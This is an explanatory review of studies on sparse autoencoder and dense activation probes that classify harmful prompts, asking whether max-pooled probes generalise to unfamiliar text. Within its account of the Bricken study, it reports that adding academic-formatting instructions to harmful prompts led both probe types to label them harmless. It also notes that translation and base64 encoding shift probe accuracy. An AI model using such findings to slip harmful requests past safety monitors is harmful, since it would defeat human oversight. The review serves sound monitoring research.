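# Do max-pooled sparse autoencoder probes generalise poorly to out-of-distribution text?

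## What is a max-pooled sparse autoencoder probe?

A max-pooled sparse autoencoder probe is a text classifier that works on the internal states of a language model. A second network, the sparse autoencoder, breaks those states into thousands of signals, and the classifier receives only the highest value each signal reaches in the text. The claim examined here is that such probes generalise poorly, meaning that they do well on text like their training data but lose accuracy on text that differs from it in source, style, language, length or format.

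This claim is usually based on three studies, which ran different tests. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), classified prompts about biological weapons, with and without max-pooling, and tried the classifiers on several other datasets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), used out-of-distribution test text only for probes that read the final token, not for their pooled probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in a 2025 research post, looked for harmful intent in prompts and included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training) in the test set. These differences matter because the probe has several parts, and any of them could cause a loss of accuracy.

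### From text to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A text of $T$ tokens therefore has $T$ activations at a given layer, $x_1, \dots, x_T$, each with $d$ dimensions. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model used in two of the three studies, $d$ is 3,584.

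A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while the language model itself stays fixed. The usual choice is logistic regression. It multiplies each dimension by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and turns the resulting score into a probability:

$$s = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training finds the weights that maximise the probability of the correct labels, with a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, shrinks them all but leaves nearly all of them nonzero. An L1 penalty, on their absolute values, sets many of them to exactly zero. A probe on raw activations is called a dense probe and normally uses an L2 penalty.

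A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the standard form. An encoder $f$ turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from it:

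$$z = f(x), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the simplest SAEs the encoder is one linear map with every negative result set to zero, $z = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, which many papers call a feature, and each column of $D$ is the direction that one latent contributes. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \Omega(z)$$

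The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The second, $\Omega$, penalises active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latent values, which also shrinks them. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of latents per token, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, below which it counts as zero. The SAE learns its dictionary without labels from a large body of text, generally before anyone has decided what to classify with it.

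An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero on a token. One SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used has a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 114, so fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a typical token. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a single recognisable concept, such as a mention of disease or a line of Python.

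An SAE probe is logistic regression on $z$ instead of $x$, usually with the L1 penalty. Researchers often select $k$ latents first, which gives a k-sparse probe. The simplest way to choose them is to keep the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the positive and negative training examples.

### From many tokens to one score

The label applies to a whole text ("this prompt asks for help with a weapon"), and logistic regression takes one vector of fixed length. But the language model produces one vector per token, which can mean five for a short headline or thousands for a long document, so the probe needs a rule for combining these vectors into one. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared nineteen such rules and noted that published work typically uses one without evaluating the alternatives.

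A last-token probe throws away everything except the end:

$$s = w \cdot z_T + b$$

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the final token's activation can hold a summary of the text, because in the models at issue each token's activation depends on all the tokens before it. The method depends on the model having carried the relevant information forward to that position.

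Mean-pooling averages every latent over the text:

$$\bar{z}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j}, \qquad s = w \cdot \bar{z} + b$$

Mean pooling weights all tokens equally, so a latent that activates on only a few tokens has little effect on the average. For example, a latent that reaches 5 on one token of a 500-token text and is zero on the rest has a mean of 0.01.

Max-pooling keeps each latent's largest value instead:

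$$m_j = \max_{t} z_{t,j}, \qquad s = w \cdot m + b$$

With max-pooling, the same latent enters the classifier with a value of 5, however long the text is. Max-pooling also makes the probe sensitive to outliers, because one stray activation counts as much as a real one.

Score pooling puts the classifier first. It scores every token separately and then combines the scores, for example by their maximum:

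$$s = \max_{t}\,(w \cdot z_t + b)$$

Attention pooling, finally, learns from the labelled examples how much each token should count. In the version of Kantamneni and colleagues, which works on raw activations, one learned vector $q$ sets the weight of each token and another, $v$, sets what the token contributes:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q \cdot x_u}}, \qquad s = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t)$$

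Max-pooling is easy to confuse with score pooling. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026), a paper on detecting false statements in model output, distinguishes methods that score each token and then pool the scores from methods that pool the token vectors and then score the result once. The order makes no difference for averages, because the score is linear and the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean. It matters for maxima because a classifier that sees pooled latents can combine evidence from different tokens. The maximum of one latent may come from the first sentence and the maximum of another from the last. Under score pooling, all the evidence must come from one token. If no weight is negative, the max-pooled score is never lower than the maximum of the token scores, but if some weights are negative, either can be higher.

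The literature uses "max" for two different operations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the maximum of the token scores. Smith and colleagues also mention that option, but they use "max-probing" to mean taking the maximum of each latent across tokens before computing a score.

Neither operation needs an SAE. Fujikawa and Sato's detector applies a linear map to each activation, sets negative results to zero, takes the maximum of each output over the tokens and finishes with a linear classifier. A max-pooled probe on the simplest kind of SAE does the same calculation, except that the detector's first map was trained on labelled examples. The MultiMax probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is similar. It learns several directions, takes the highest value along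 each and adds these up.

Researchers can also max-pool raw activations, dimension by dimension, but the result is harder to interpret. A latent is zero on most tokens and positive on a few, so its maximum shows whether it was active anywhere and how strongly. A raw dimension regularly takes both positive and negative values, and Kantamneni and colleagues doubt that single dimensions have any special status. Rotating the coordinate axes would not affect what a last-token dense probe can do, because its weights could rotate with them, but max-pooling along the new axes would give different values.

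### An example with three tokens

Suppose a probe should flag texts about the spread of disease through the air. It uses three latents, one for disease, one for spraying and one for thanks, with weights 3, 3 and −1 and a bias of −4. A score above zero means "flag". The text has three tokens:

| Token | Disease | Spraying | Thanks | Score of this token alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
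| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 − 4 = −5 |

The last-token probe gives −5. Mean-pooling sets each latent to one third and gives 5/3 − 4, or about −2.3. Score pooling gives −1, the highest score of any single token. Attention pooling over these latents, with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, gives −1.4. No choice of weights could raise this above −1, because the result is always an average of the token scores. Max-pooling gives the vector (1, 1, 1), which scores 3 + 3 − 1 − 4 = +1, so it is the only one of these methods that flags the text.

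The pooled vector is the same for a question about spraying a virus as for a note that mentions a flu jab, a can of fly spray and a thank-you.

The disagreement can also run the other way. Take a two-token text in which the first token activates disease and spraying together, (1, 1, 0), and the second is effusively grateful, (0, 0, 3). The first token scores +2 and the second −7, so score pooling flags the text. Max-pooling sees (1, 1, 3), gets −1 and lets it pass: the gratitude cancels evidence from elsewhere in the text. (In practice each method would train its own weights and bias, which would repair some of these errors and introduce others.)

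### Why researchers expected sparsity to help

SAE latents are computed from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they usually contain less. A dense probe should therefore be hard to beat on data like the training data. The hope was that SAE probes would do better than dense probes on data unlike the training data.

Smith and colleagues sort what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern peculiar to the training examples, and it disappears given enough data. A spurious correlation holds throughout the source of the training data but breaks outside it. For example, if all the harmful prompts in a collection happen to lack a final full stop, a probe that detects full stops will do well on every prompt from that collection, including ones it has never seen. True signal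 holds everywhere. Spurious correlations and true signal both fit the training data, so which of them a probe learns depends heavily on the method's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some solutions over others.

Sparsity looked like an advantage on out-of-distribution text. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 adjustable weights and can combine many weak signals from formatting, topic and tone. A probe restricted to, say, 16 latents can use only 16 concepts. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would represent each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. If so, the best small set of latents should consist mostly of relevant concepts, and a classifier built on them should still work on text from a different source. Kantamneni and colleagues expected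 sparsity to help when training examples were few, classes were very unequal, labels were wrong or the test text had shifted. As a further safeguard, a person can read the list of latents and remove any that are irrelevant.

Every step of this argument can fail. The target concept may not be a simple function of a few others, or the SAE may lack clean latents for the relevant concepts. The weakest step is probably the idea that sparsity favours the right concepts. A latent for full stops is as sparse and as easy to interpret as a latent for violence, and if it predicts the training labels well, a sparse probe will select it. Smith and colleagues later listed this among the possible flaws in their argument.

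Marks, an interpretability researcher, went further in a comment on their post, arguing that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and he found the conceptual case for that somewhat weak. He thought a fairer test of interpretability would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones to include. His objection limits what we can conclude about SAEs from a bad result, but the experiments are still just as informative about probes.

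### Measuring generalisation

Most of the studies report the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example $x^+$ a higher score than a random negative one $x^-$:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

The AUC is the fraction of positive–negative pairs of texts in which the positive text scores higher, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, if two positive texts score 1 and −1 and two negative texts score 0 and −2, the positive text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

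AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores. Suppose a new source of text lowers all four scores by 5. The ranking is unchanged and the AUC is still 0.75, but a system that flags scores above zero would flag nothing. A deployed probe with a high AUC on unfamiliar text may therefore still need recalibration to work there.

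How to interpret the AUC also depends on the test text. Held-out text comes from the same distribution as the training text but isn't used in training. Testing on it reveals when a probe has memorised noise, but not when it relies on a spurious correlation that the held-out examples share. Out-of-distribution (OOD) text differs systematically from the training text, for instance because it comes from another website or is in another language. Kantamneni and colleagues call their version covariate shift, the standard term for a change in the inputs but not in the rule for labelling them. For example, a request for a weapon keeps the same label when it is translated from English into French.

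"Generalises poorly" can mean that a probe scores much lower on OOD text than on held-out text, or that it scores lower than a rival probe on the same OOD text. A probe that falls from 0.99 to 0.90 loses more than one that falls from 0.88 to 0.85, but it still classifies the OOD text better.

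## What did Bricken and colleagues find in 2024?

Bricken and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask a language model for help with biological weapons. They work on the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they published the work as an informal note. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper".

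Bricken and colleagues were interested in such probes because a probe might fail on different prompts from other safeguards, such as fine-tuning or a system prompt, and so complement them. They compared latents with raw activations as the probe's input. They concluded that latents had advantages in a few situations but added a lot of complexity, and that activations might be better where accuracy matters most.

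### Models, autoencoders and test sets

The experiments used two language models. One was an 18-layer model that the team had already studied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short research notes. The other was Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The probes read the middle layer of each model. The SAE for Sonnet had about a million latents.

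The researchers adapted the SAEs to the task because even their largest SAE for Sonnet, with 34 million latents, had few latents specific to biological weapons. Four of them report this in a companion note in the same collection. The closest latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The team therefore added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data. Afterwards, the most important latent for predicting harmful prompts responded to discussion of modifying pathogens.

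This oversampling helps explain the later results, because it fitted the dictionary to the task, and to synthetic text in particular. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs with and without the extra text, and found that it improved the latent probe on every test set except "human", which contains human prompts.

Formatting also mattered. Developers usually fine-tune chat models on conversations in which tags mark the human and assistant turns. Bricken and colleagues found that the SAE and the classifier should both use tagged text if the language model was trained on it, and untagged text if it was not. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved the latent probes, and the researchers say that consistency matters for activation probes too. This requirement is easy to miss. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had trained Anthropic's earlier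 SAEs for Sonnet without any tagged conversations, although Sonnet had been trained on them.

The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then tested them on synthetic sets numbered 1 to 5 and on the human set. Set 1 came from the same distribution as the training data, and set 3 was a translated and encoded version of set 2. The classifiers used the usual penalties, L1 for latents and L2 for activations. The researchers set the strength of each penalty to the value that worked best on held-out prompts from set 1. The main Sonnet experiment omitted set 1 and tuned on set 2 instead. The held-out synthetic prompts share patterns with the training prompts, so this tuning did not favour settings that would work on prompts from another source.

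### Synthetic prompts against human prompts

On the 18-layer model, max-pooling clearly beat last-token reading on the synthetic sets, for both latents and activations. With max-pooling, the latent probes did about as well as the activation probes, or perhaps slightly better. Bricken and colleagues say that pooling put latents ahead on every synthetic set.

On the human set, last-token reading beat max-pooling instead. The researchers describe this as a difference between the two ways of reading a prompt and do not say it applies only to latents.

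The Sonnet results had a similar pattern. Max-pooled latents did best on the synthetic sets, while activations did slightly better than latents on the human set.

The human-set result is the part of the study that supports the claim that max-pooled SAE probes generalise poorly. Tillman and Mossing (2025) cite the study for this claim, together with those of Kantamneni and Smith, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI. However, the human set showed that max-pooled probes did worse than last-token probes on the same unfamiliar prompts, not how far either kind fell from its score on synthetic text. If max-pooled activations also did worse than last-token activations, the reversal is evidence against max-pooling in general, with or without an SAE. The slight lead of activations over latents on Sonnet is the only part of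 the human-set result that counts against the SAE itself.

The benefit of max-pooling raw activations may also be limited to these synthetic prompts. Tillman and Mossing applied the method to GPT-4o, using an SAE with about 512,000 latents that was not trained on text chosen for their tasks. They tried to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooling generally improved their latent probes but made their activation probes worse. They had expected this because single dimensions of an activation probably have no meaning on their own. Kantamneni and colleagues object to the max-pooled activation baseline for the same reason.

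It is less obvious why max-pooling helped so much on the synthetic sets. Smith and colleagues suggest that the evidence in the biology prompts was scattered through the text, and that taking the maximum over all tokens can collect it.

### Two tentative explanations

Bricken and colleagues say they are not sure why last-token reading did better on the human set, but they offer two possible explanations. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times more active latents per prompt, so the classifier may overfit to the synthetic data. The synthetic data also contain spurious correlations, which the human prompts may lack.

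The first explanation can't mean overfitting by memorising noise. A probe that had memorised its training prompts should have done badly on new synthetic prompts, but the max-pooled probes did best there. Whatever they learned beyond what the last-token probes learned was useful across synthetic text. If it was harmful elsewhere, it was a set of spurious correlations shared by the synthetic prompts. On this reading, the two explanations are the same, because more active latents give the classifier more of these shared patterns to choose from.

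The number of active latents does not help explain a loss for max-pooled activations, because almost every dimension of an activation is non-zero on every token. If the reversal was as strong for activations as for latents, something else must have contributed, perhaps the sensitivity of a maximum to stray values.

The researchers did not test either explanation directly. They could, for example, have limited the max-pooled probe to as many latents as are active on the last token. They point out that both ways of reading a prompt discard information, and suggest that attention pooling might do better for both latents and activations.

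### The formatting latent

They did, however, identify one of the spurious correlations. Many latents have a recognisable meaning, so the researchers could read the prompts that activated the most heavily weighted ones. One latent with a large negative weight was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a required word count or heading style. It pushed the classifier towards "harmless", although such instructions have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

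The latent was active in 10–15% of the prompts in synthetic sets 1 to 3, and a large majority of the prompts that activated it were harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in its training data. Bricken and colleagues add that a language model might reasonably associate academic style with harmless conversations.

They then set this latent to zero everywhere and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on sets 1 to 3 but not on sets 4 and 5, and it did not really change on the human set. This is what one would expect of a spurious correlation.

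If reliance on this latent had been the main reason for the weak result on the human set, removing it should have improved the score there. The score did not change, so this particular spurious correlation does not seem to account for much of the gap. The latent may rarely have been decisive on human prompts, or the retrained classifier may have switched to other latents that carry the same information. (An SAE with a million latents is likely to have several that respond to academic writing.) Spurious correlations in general remain a plausible cause of the reversal.

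Dense probes had the same weakness. When the researchers inserted text that activates this latent into harmful prompts, both the sparse latent probe and the dense activation probe classified almost all of them as harmless. The sparse probe was easier to inspect but no less dependent on the pattern. The L1 penalty did not remove the formatting latent because that latent predicted the labels well, which goes against the hope that a sparse probe would prefer relevant concepts.

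### Translated and encoded prompts

The latent probe also did better than the activation probe on synthetic set 3. This set consists of the prompts from set 2, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into encodings such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues call it "highly out of distribution". The latent probe reached an AUC of 0.96 and the activation probe 0.90, which means they ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 4% and 10% of pairs respectively. The gap was larger than on set 2.

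The researchers do not say whether these two probes used max-pooling or only the last token. Max-pooling is more likely, since they credit it for the latents' lead on every synthetic set. If so, a max-pooled SAE probe generalised better than a dense probe here.

They also describe a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia. The activation probe classified it differently depending on whether the writer used full spelling or text-message shorthand, while the latent probe correctly labelled both versions harmless. This is a single example, but it fits the result on set 3. Templeton and colleagues' finding that many latents in their Sonnet SAEs respond to the same concept in several languages also fits that result, because a probe built on such latents should keep working after translation.

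This result is compatible with the human-set result because the two tests changed different things. Translation changes a prompt's wording but not its content, so a spurious correlation in the content survives. For example, a request for 2,000 words with headings in a harmless prompt is still there in the Korean version. The formatting latent was active in set 3 about as often as in sets 1 and 2, and removing it lowered performance there too. Part of the latent probe's success on the translated prompts therefore came from a pattern unrelated to danger. That doesn't explain its lead over the activation probe, which had also learned the pattern.

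Latents did better than activations on set 3 but not on the human set, where max-pooling did worse. Set 3 is a better test of whether a probe recognises a concept in unfamiliar wording, while the human set is a better test of whether it has learned the right concept, because the human prompts come from another source and may not share the patterns of the synthetic ones. A monitoring system would need both abilities.

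Bricken and colleagues saw another sign of good generalisation in decision trees, which classify a prompt through a series of yes-or-no tests on single inputs. They used held-out prompts from set 1 to choose a limit of five tests in a row. The trees did worse than logistic regression, but trees on latents did better than trees on activations. The researchers say they would expect this if each latent has a single meaning and generalises well. Having a single meaning may be enough to explain the result, because a tree tests one input at a time. This suits latents but is a handicap with activations, where the useful information is usually spread over many dimensions. In a small example with three latents, all the thresholds were close to zero, so the tree tested only whether each latent was active.

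### The residual probe

In the remaining experiment, Bricken and colleagues studied the reconstruction error, which they call the residual. They wanted to know whether latents sometimes do worse than activations because the SAE leaves out information.

They subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the true activation and trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the difference. They then added this classifier's probability for each prompt to the latents as one more input, and trained the usual L1 probe on the combined inputs. This closed the gap in the cases where latents had done worse than activations. Their example is a Sonnet experiment with last-token probes, so it doesn't involve pooling.

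Surprisingly, a probe on the residual alone did about as well as probes on the latents or the full activations. If the SAE had captured everything relevant to the task, a probe on what it left out should have performed close to chance.

Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but they suggest that shrinkage may be responsible. Templeton and colleagues describe this as a known problem with L1 penalties: the SAE systematically underestimates the latents that are active. The simplest case shows how this leaves traces behind. Suppose that an activation consists of a single concept with strength $a$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, so that $x = a\,v$, and that the SAE has a latent $z$ for exactly this direction. Training then favours the value of $z$ that minimises

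$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

For $a$ larger than $\lambda/2$, the minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, and the residual is

$$x - z\,v = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,v$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a concept of strength 10 gives a latent of 9 and leaves 1 in the residual. A concept of strength 5 gives a latent of 4 and also leaves 1. The residual therefore shows that the concept is present but not how strong it is, and a probe can compensate for the small trace with a larger weight. A concept of strength 0.5 gives a latent of zero and stays entirely in the residual. In a real SAE, many directions overlap and the traces are less uniform, but the residual would still contain a faint copy of the active latents along with whatever the SAE missed.

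Other work suggests that the residual is closely related to the activation for more general reasons. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for a Gemma model and found that a linear transformation of the activation could predict a large fraction of the error. If the residual is roughly $Mx$ for some fixed matrix $M$, then a probe with weights $w$ on the residual computes

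$$w \cdot (Mx) = (M^{\top} w) \cdot x$$

This is a dense probe on the original activation, restricted to the directions that $M$ preserves. The reconstructions of the earlier Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the residual could contain up to 35% of the variance for the probe to use.

These explanations make it harder to tell why the gap closed. The SAE might have discarded information that the latent probe needed. But the residual probe was about as good as the activation probe, so adding its output to the latents was almost like adding the output of a dense probe, and the combined classifier could rely on that. The gap would then close even if the latents contained all the necessary information and the L1 probe had used it less well.

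## What did Kantamneni and colleagues test in 2025?

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks, compared with the single task Bricken and colleagues used, and looked for conditions under which SAE probes have an advantage over dense ones. They tested last-token probes on out-of-distribution text and max-pooled probes on text like the training data. They did not test max-pooled SAE probes on out-of-distribution text, so the paper contains no direct measurement of how such probes generalise.

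### Tasks and method

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy or whether one sentence follows from another. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where dense probes did best, and SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection.

The SAE probes were k-sparse, and the researchers chose the latents by the difference between class averages. If $z_j^{(i)}$ is the value of latent $j$ on the last token of text $i$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the positive and negative training texts, this difference is

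$$\Delta_j = \left|\, \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} z_j^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} z_j^{(i)} \,\right|$$

They usually kept 16 or 128 latents.

This simple rule favours latents with large values. Suppose one latent is 1 on every positive text and 0 on every negative text. It separates the classes perfectly, and its difference is 1. Another latent is 10 on half of the positive texts and on 30% of the negative ones, and 0 otherwise. Its averages are 5 and 3, so its difference is 2 and it ranks higher, although it is a much worse classifier. With $k = 128$ the perfect latent would probably be selected anyway, but with a very small $k$ it might not be.

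The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods for classifying activations, including logistic regression, improves results. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation examples, which resemble the training data and are set aside for this choice, and then measured its AUC on test examples. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plentiful data and balanced classes, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly when SAE probes were included. Including them also brought no gain on average when there were few training examples, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

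These results disappointed the two lead authors, Kantamneni and Engels. A few months earlier, they had posted preliminary results titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", which showed advantages when data was scarce and when labels were wrong. The larger study did not confirm those advantages.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's (2025) summary of the finished paper, argued that using the same layer for every task is unfair to SAE probes. A model may represent a concept with a few latents at one layer but not at layer 20. A dense probe at layer 20 can still combine many weakly related signals, whereas a k-sparse probe can use only $k$ latents. Someone replied that this could favour dense probes somewhat but doubted that it made a big difference, though nobody in the exchange had run the comparison.

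### Last-token probes on unfamiliar text

For the distribution-shift experiment, the researchers trained probes on eight of the tasks as usual and then tested them on 300 altered examples each:

| Task | Change in the test text |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | Harder examples from an existing test collection |
| Does one text logically entail another? | Harder examples from the same collection |
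| Does the text mention a given phrase? (three tasks: "living room", "social security", "control group") | Another language |
| Was this historical figure male, American or a politician? (three tasks) | Altered names, or cartoon characters instead of historical figures |

The validation examples resemble the training text rather than the test text, so they are unsuitable for the selection procedure here. The researchers therefore compared one dense logistic regression with one SAE probe on each task. The dense probe usually generalised better.

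This experiment provides limited evidence. The researchers ran it only on Gemma-2-9B, although they repeated most of their other tests on a Llama model. The test sets are also small. If the 300 examples are split evenly between the classes, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a small difference on a single task means little.

The choice of SAE may also have slightly handicapped the SAE probe. The researchers had found that SAEs with a higher L0 make better probes, and elsewhere they used the highest L0 available. For this experiment, there was an SAE of the same width with an L0 of 193, but they used one with an L0 of 114 because Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, had descriptions for it.

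In the preliminary version of the experiment, Subhash and Josh used an SAE with a million latents and an L0 of 193, and gave the probe 100 latents. On most of the eight tasks, the difference between SAE and dense probes was within the margin of error. The exception was translation, where dense probes did clearly better. A higher L0 and a wider dictionary were therefore not enough to make SAE probes work in another language.

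Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found the opposite, with their latent probe doing better than their activation probe on translated and encoded prompts. Subhash and Josh noted the contradiction and that the Anthropic study had used one dataset and reported no margins of error. Their caution is fair, but the experiments also differed. Bricken and colleagues looked for a broad subject, biological weapons, and had trained their SAE on additional text about it, while Kantamneni and colleagues looked for particular phrases with a general-purpose SAE. An SAE may well have some latents that respond to danger in many languages and others that respond to "living room" only in English.

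### Pruning the irrelevant latents

The researchers considered two explanations for the SAE probes' poor results on shifted text. The probes might rely on latents with only a spurious connection to the task, or on relevant latents that stop working when the text changes.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested for spurious latents on three tasks where SAE probes had done badly: living rooms, entailment and politicians. For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest $\Delta_j$ and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one. They then asked OpenAI's o1 to rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. They also told o1 how the test text would differ and asked it to rank latents lower if that difference made them look spurious. Finally, they trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If spurious latents were the problem, probes trained on fewer latents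 should have done better on the shifted text.

This is close to the test that Marks considered fairer to interpretability, except that o1 replaces a person who understands the latents. Using one latent instead of eight raised the AUC on shifted text by only 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for entailment.

In the preprint, Kantamneni and colleagues write that the AUC on shifted text for the politician task "increases by 0.077 after pruning", and conclude that the task needs all eight latents. An increase would support the opposite conclusion. They also write in the appendix that pruning failed on this task, and in the caption of the accompanying figure that one dataset did not improve and needs more latents. They almost certainly meant that the AUC fell by 0.077. If so, the three changes nearly cancel out, and reducing the probes to their most relevant latent made almost no difference on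 average.

The researchers concluded from this that spurious correlations are not the main reason for the failure, since the drop from familiar to shifted text was much larger than any gain from pruning. The argument is convincing for living rooms, where the eight-latent probe scored about 0.62 on the French test set, against nearly 1.0 in English, and pruning recovered only 0.024.

It is weaker for the other two tasks because the test depends on the latents' descriptions. A latent with a relevant description can still have a spurious connection to the labels, and pruning would leave it in place. The descriptions can also be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". On the politician task, o1 apparently gave low ranks to latents that the probe needed.

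### The "living room" latent

The living-room task is the clearest example of what went wrong. The researchers reported how well each of the eight latents worked alone. The table below lists the latents in o1's order of relevance, with shortened descriptions.

| What the latent is said to respond to | AUC on English text | AUC on French text |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
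| Settings, especially indoor ones, and times | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Places and attractions, often in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Objects and materials in laboratory experiments | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The first latent is the kind researchers hope to find in an SAE. It has a clear meaning that matches the task. It separated the classes almost perfectly in English, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 on the French text.

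The researchers suspected that the latent responds only to the English words. They had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent on each translation. It was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was not active at all on the French one. Subhash and Josh had earlier found a similar latent that identified "control group" perfectly in English but did not respond to the phrase in Spanish, German or French. They attributed this to the Gemma SAEs being trained mostly on English data.

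An AUC of 0.64 is still above chance, so the latent can't have been silent on all of the French test set. Suppose that it is active on a share $p$ of the positive texts and a share $q$ of the negative ones, and that only its presence matters. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUC} = p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p-q}{2}$$

An AUC of 0.64 then means that the latent was active on 28 percentage points more of the positive texts than of the negative ones, so it lost most but not all of its usefulness in French. Perhaps it responded to other words about homes and furniture, or to phrasings of "living room" that differ from GPT-4o's translation.

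The latent for laboratory materials, in the last row of the table, did slightly better on the French text than the latent for living rooms, although o1 had judged it the least relevant. The difference is only 0.008, too small to mean much with 300 examples, but it is still odd that a latent with no apparent connection to the task did as well as the one made for it. The researchers did not investigate this further, but suggested that the description might be poor or that the French test set might have some spurious pattern of its own. For the first seven latents, o1's relevance ranking agrees fairly well with AUC on French text, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but including this latent lowers the correlation to 0.17.

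Whether the latent failed depends on the task. The positive training texts contained the English words "living room", and nothing in the data showed whether the probe should respond to those words or to their meaning. A latent that responds only to the words solves the training task perfectly, but the French test required a response to the meaning. Dense probes did much better on the translated tasks, though they had seen no more French than the SAE probes. The activations must therefore contain something that the two languages share, and a dense probe learns enough of it from English examples alone.

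The method of selecting latents made the problem worse. If the SAE has a separate latent for the French phrase, that latent would be zero on almost every English text, so its average in both classes would be close to zero, and so would $\Delta_j$. The probe could not include it, however useful it would have been on French text. Pruning can't fix this, because it only removes latents from a list already chosen using the English examples.

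### Shortcuts in the ordinary datasets

Despite the pruning result, the researchers found several spurious correlations when they looked at the best single latent for each of their ordinary tasks. One latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT-3.5 text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often in a space.

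Another latent separated three kinds of news article from the rest with AUCs of about 0.99. Its description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but the researchers think it was tracking text length. A probe that uses such a latent scores very well on ordinary test examples.

The dense probe for AI text had the same flaw. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens from a large public text collection, it gave its highest scores mostly to punctuation. Bricken and colleagues' dense probe had likewise relied on academic formatting.

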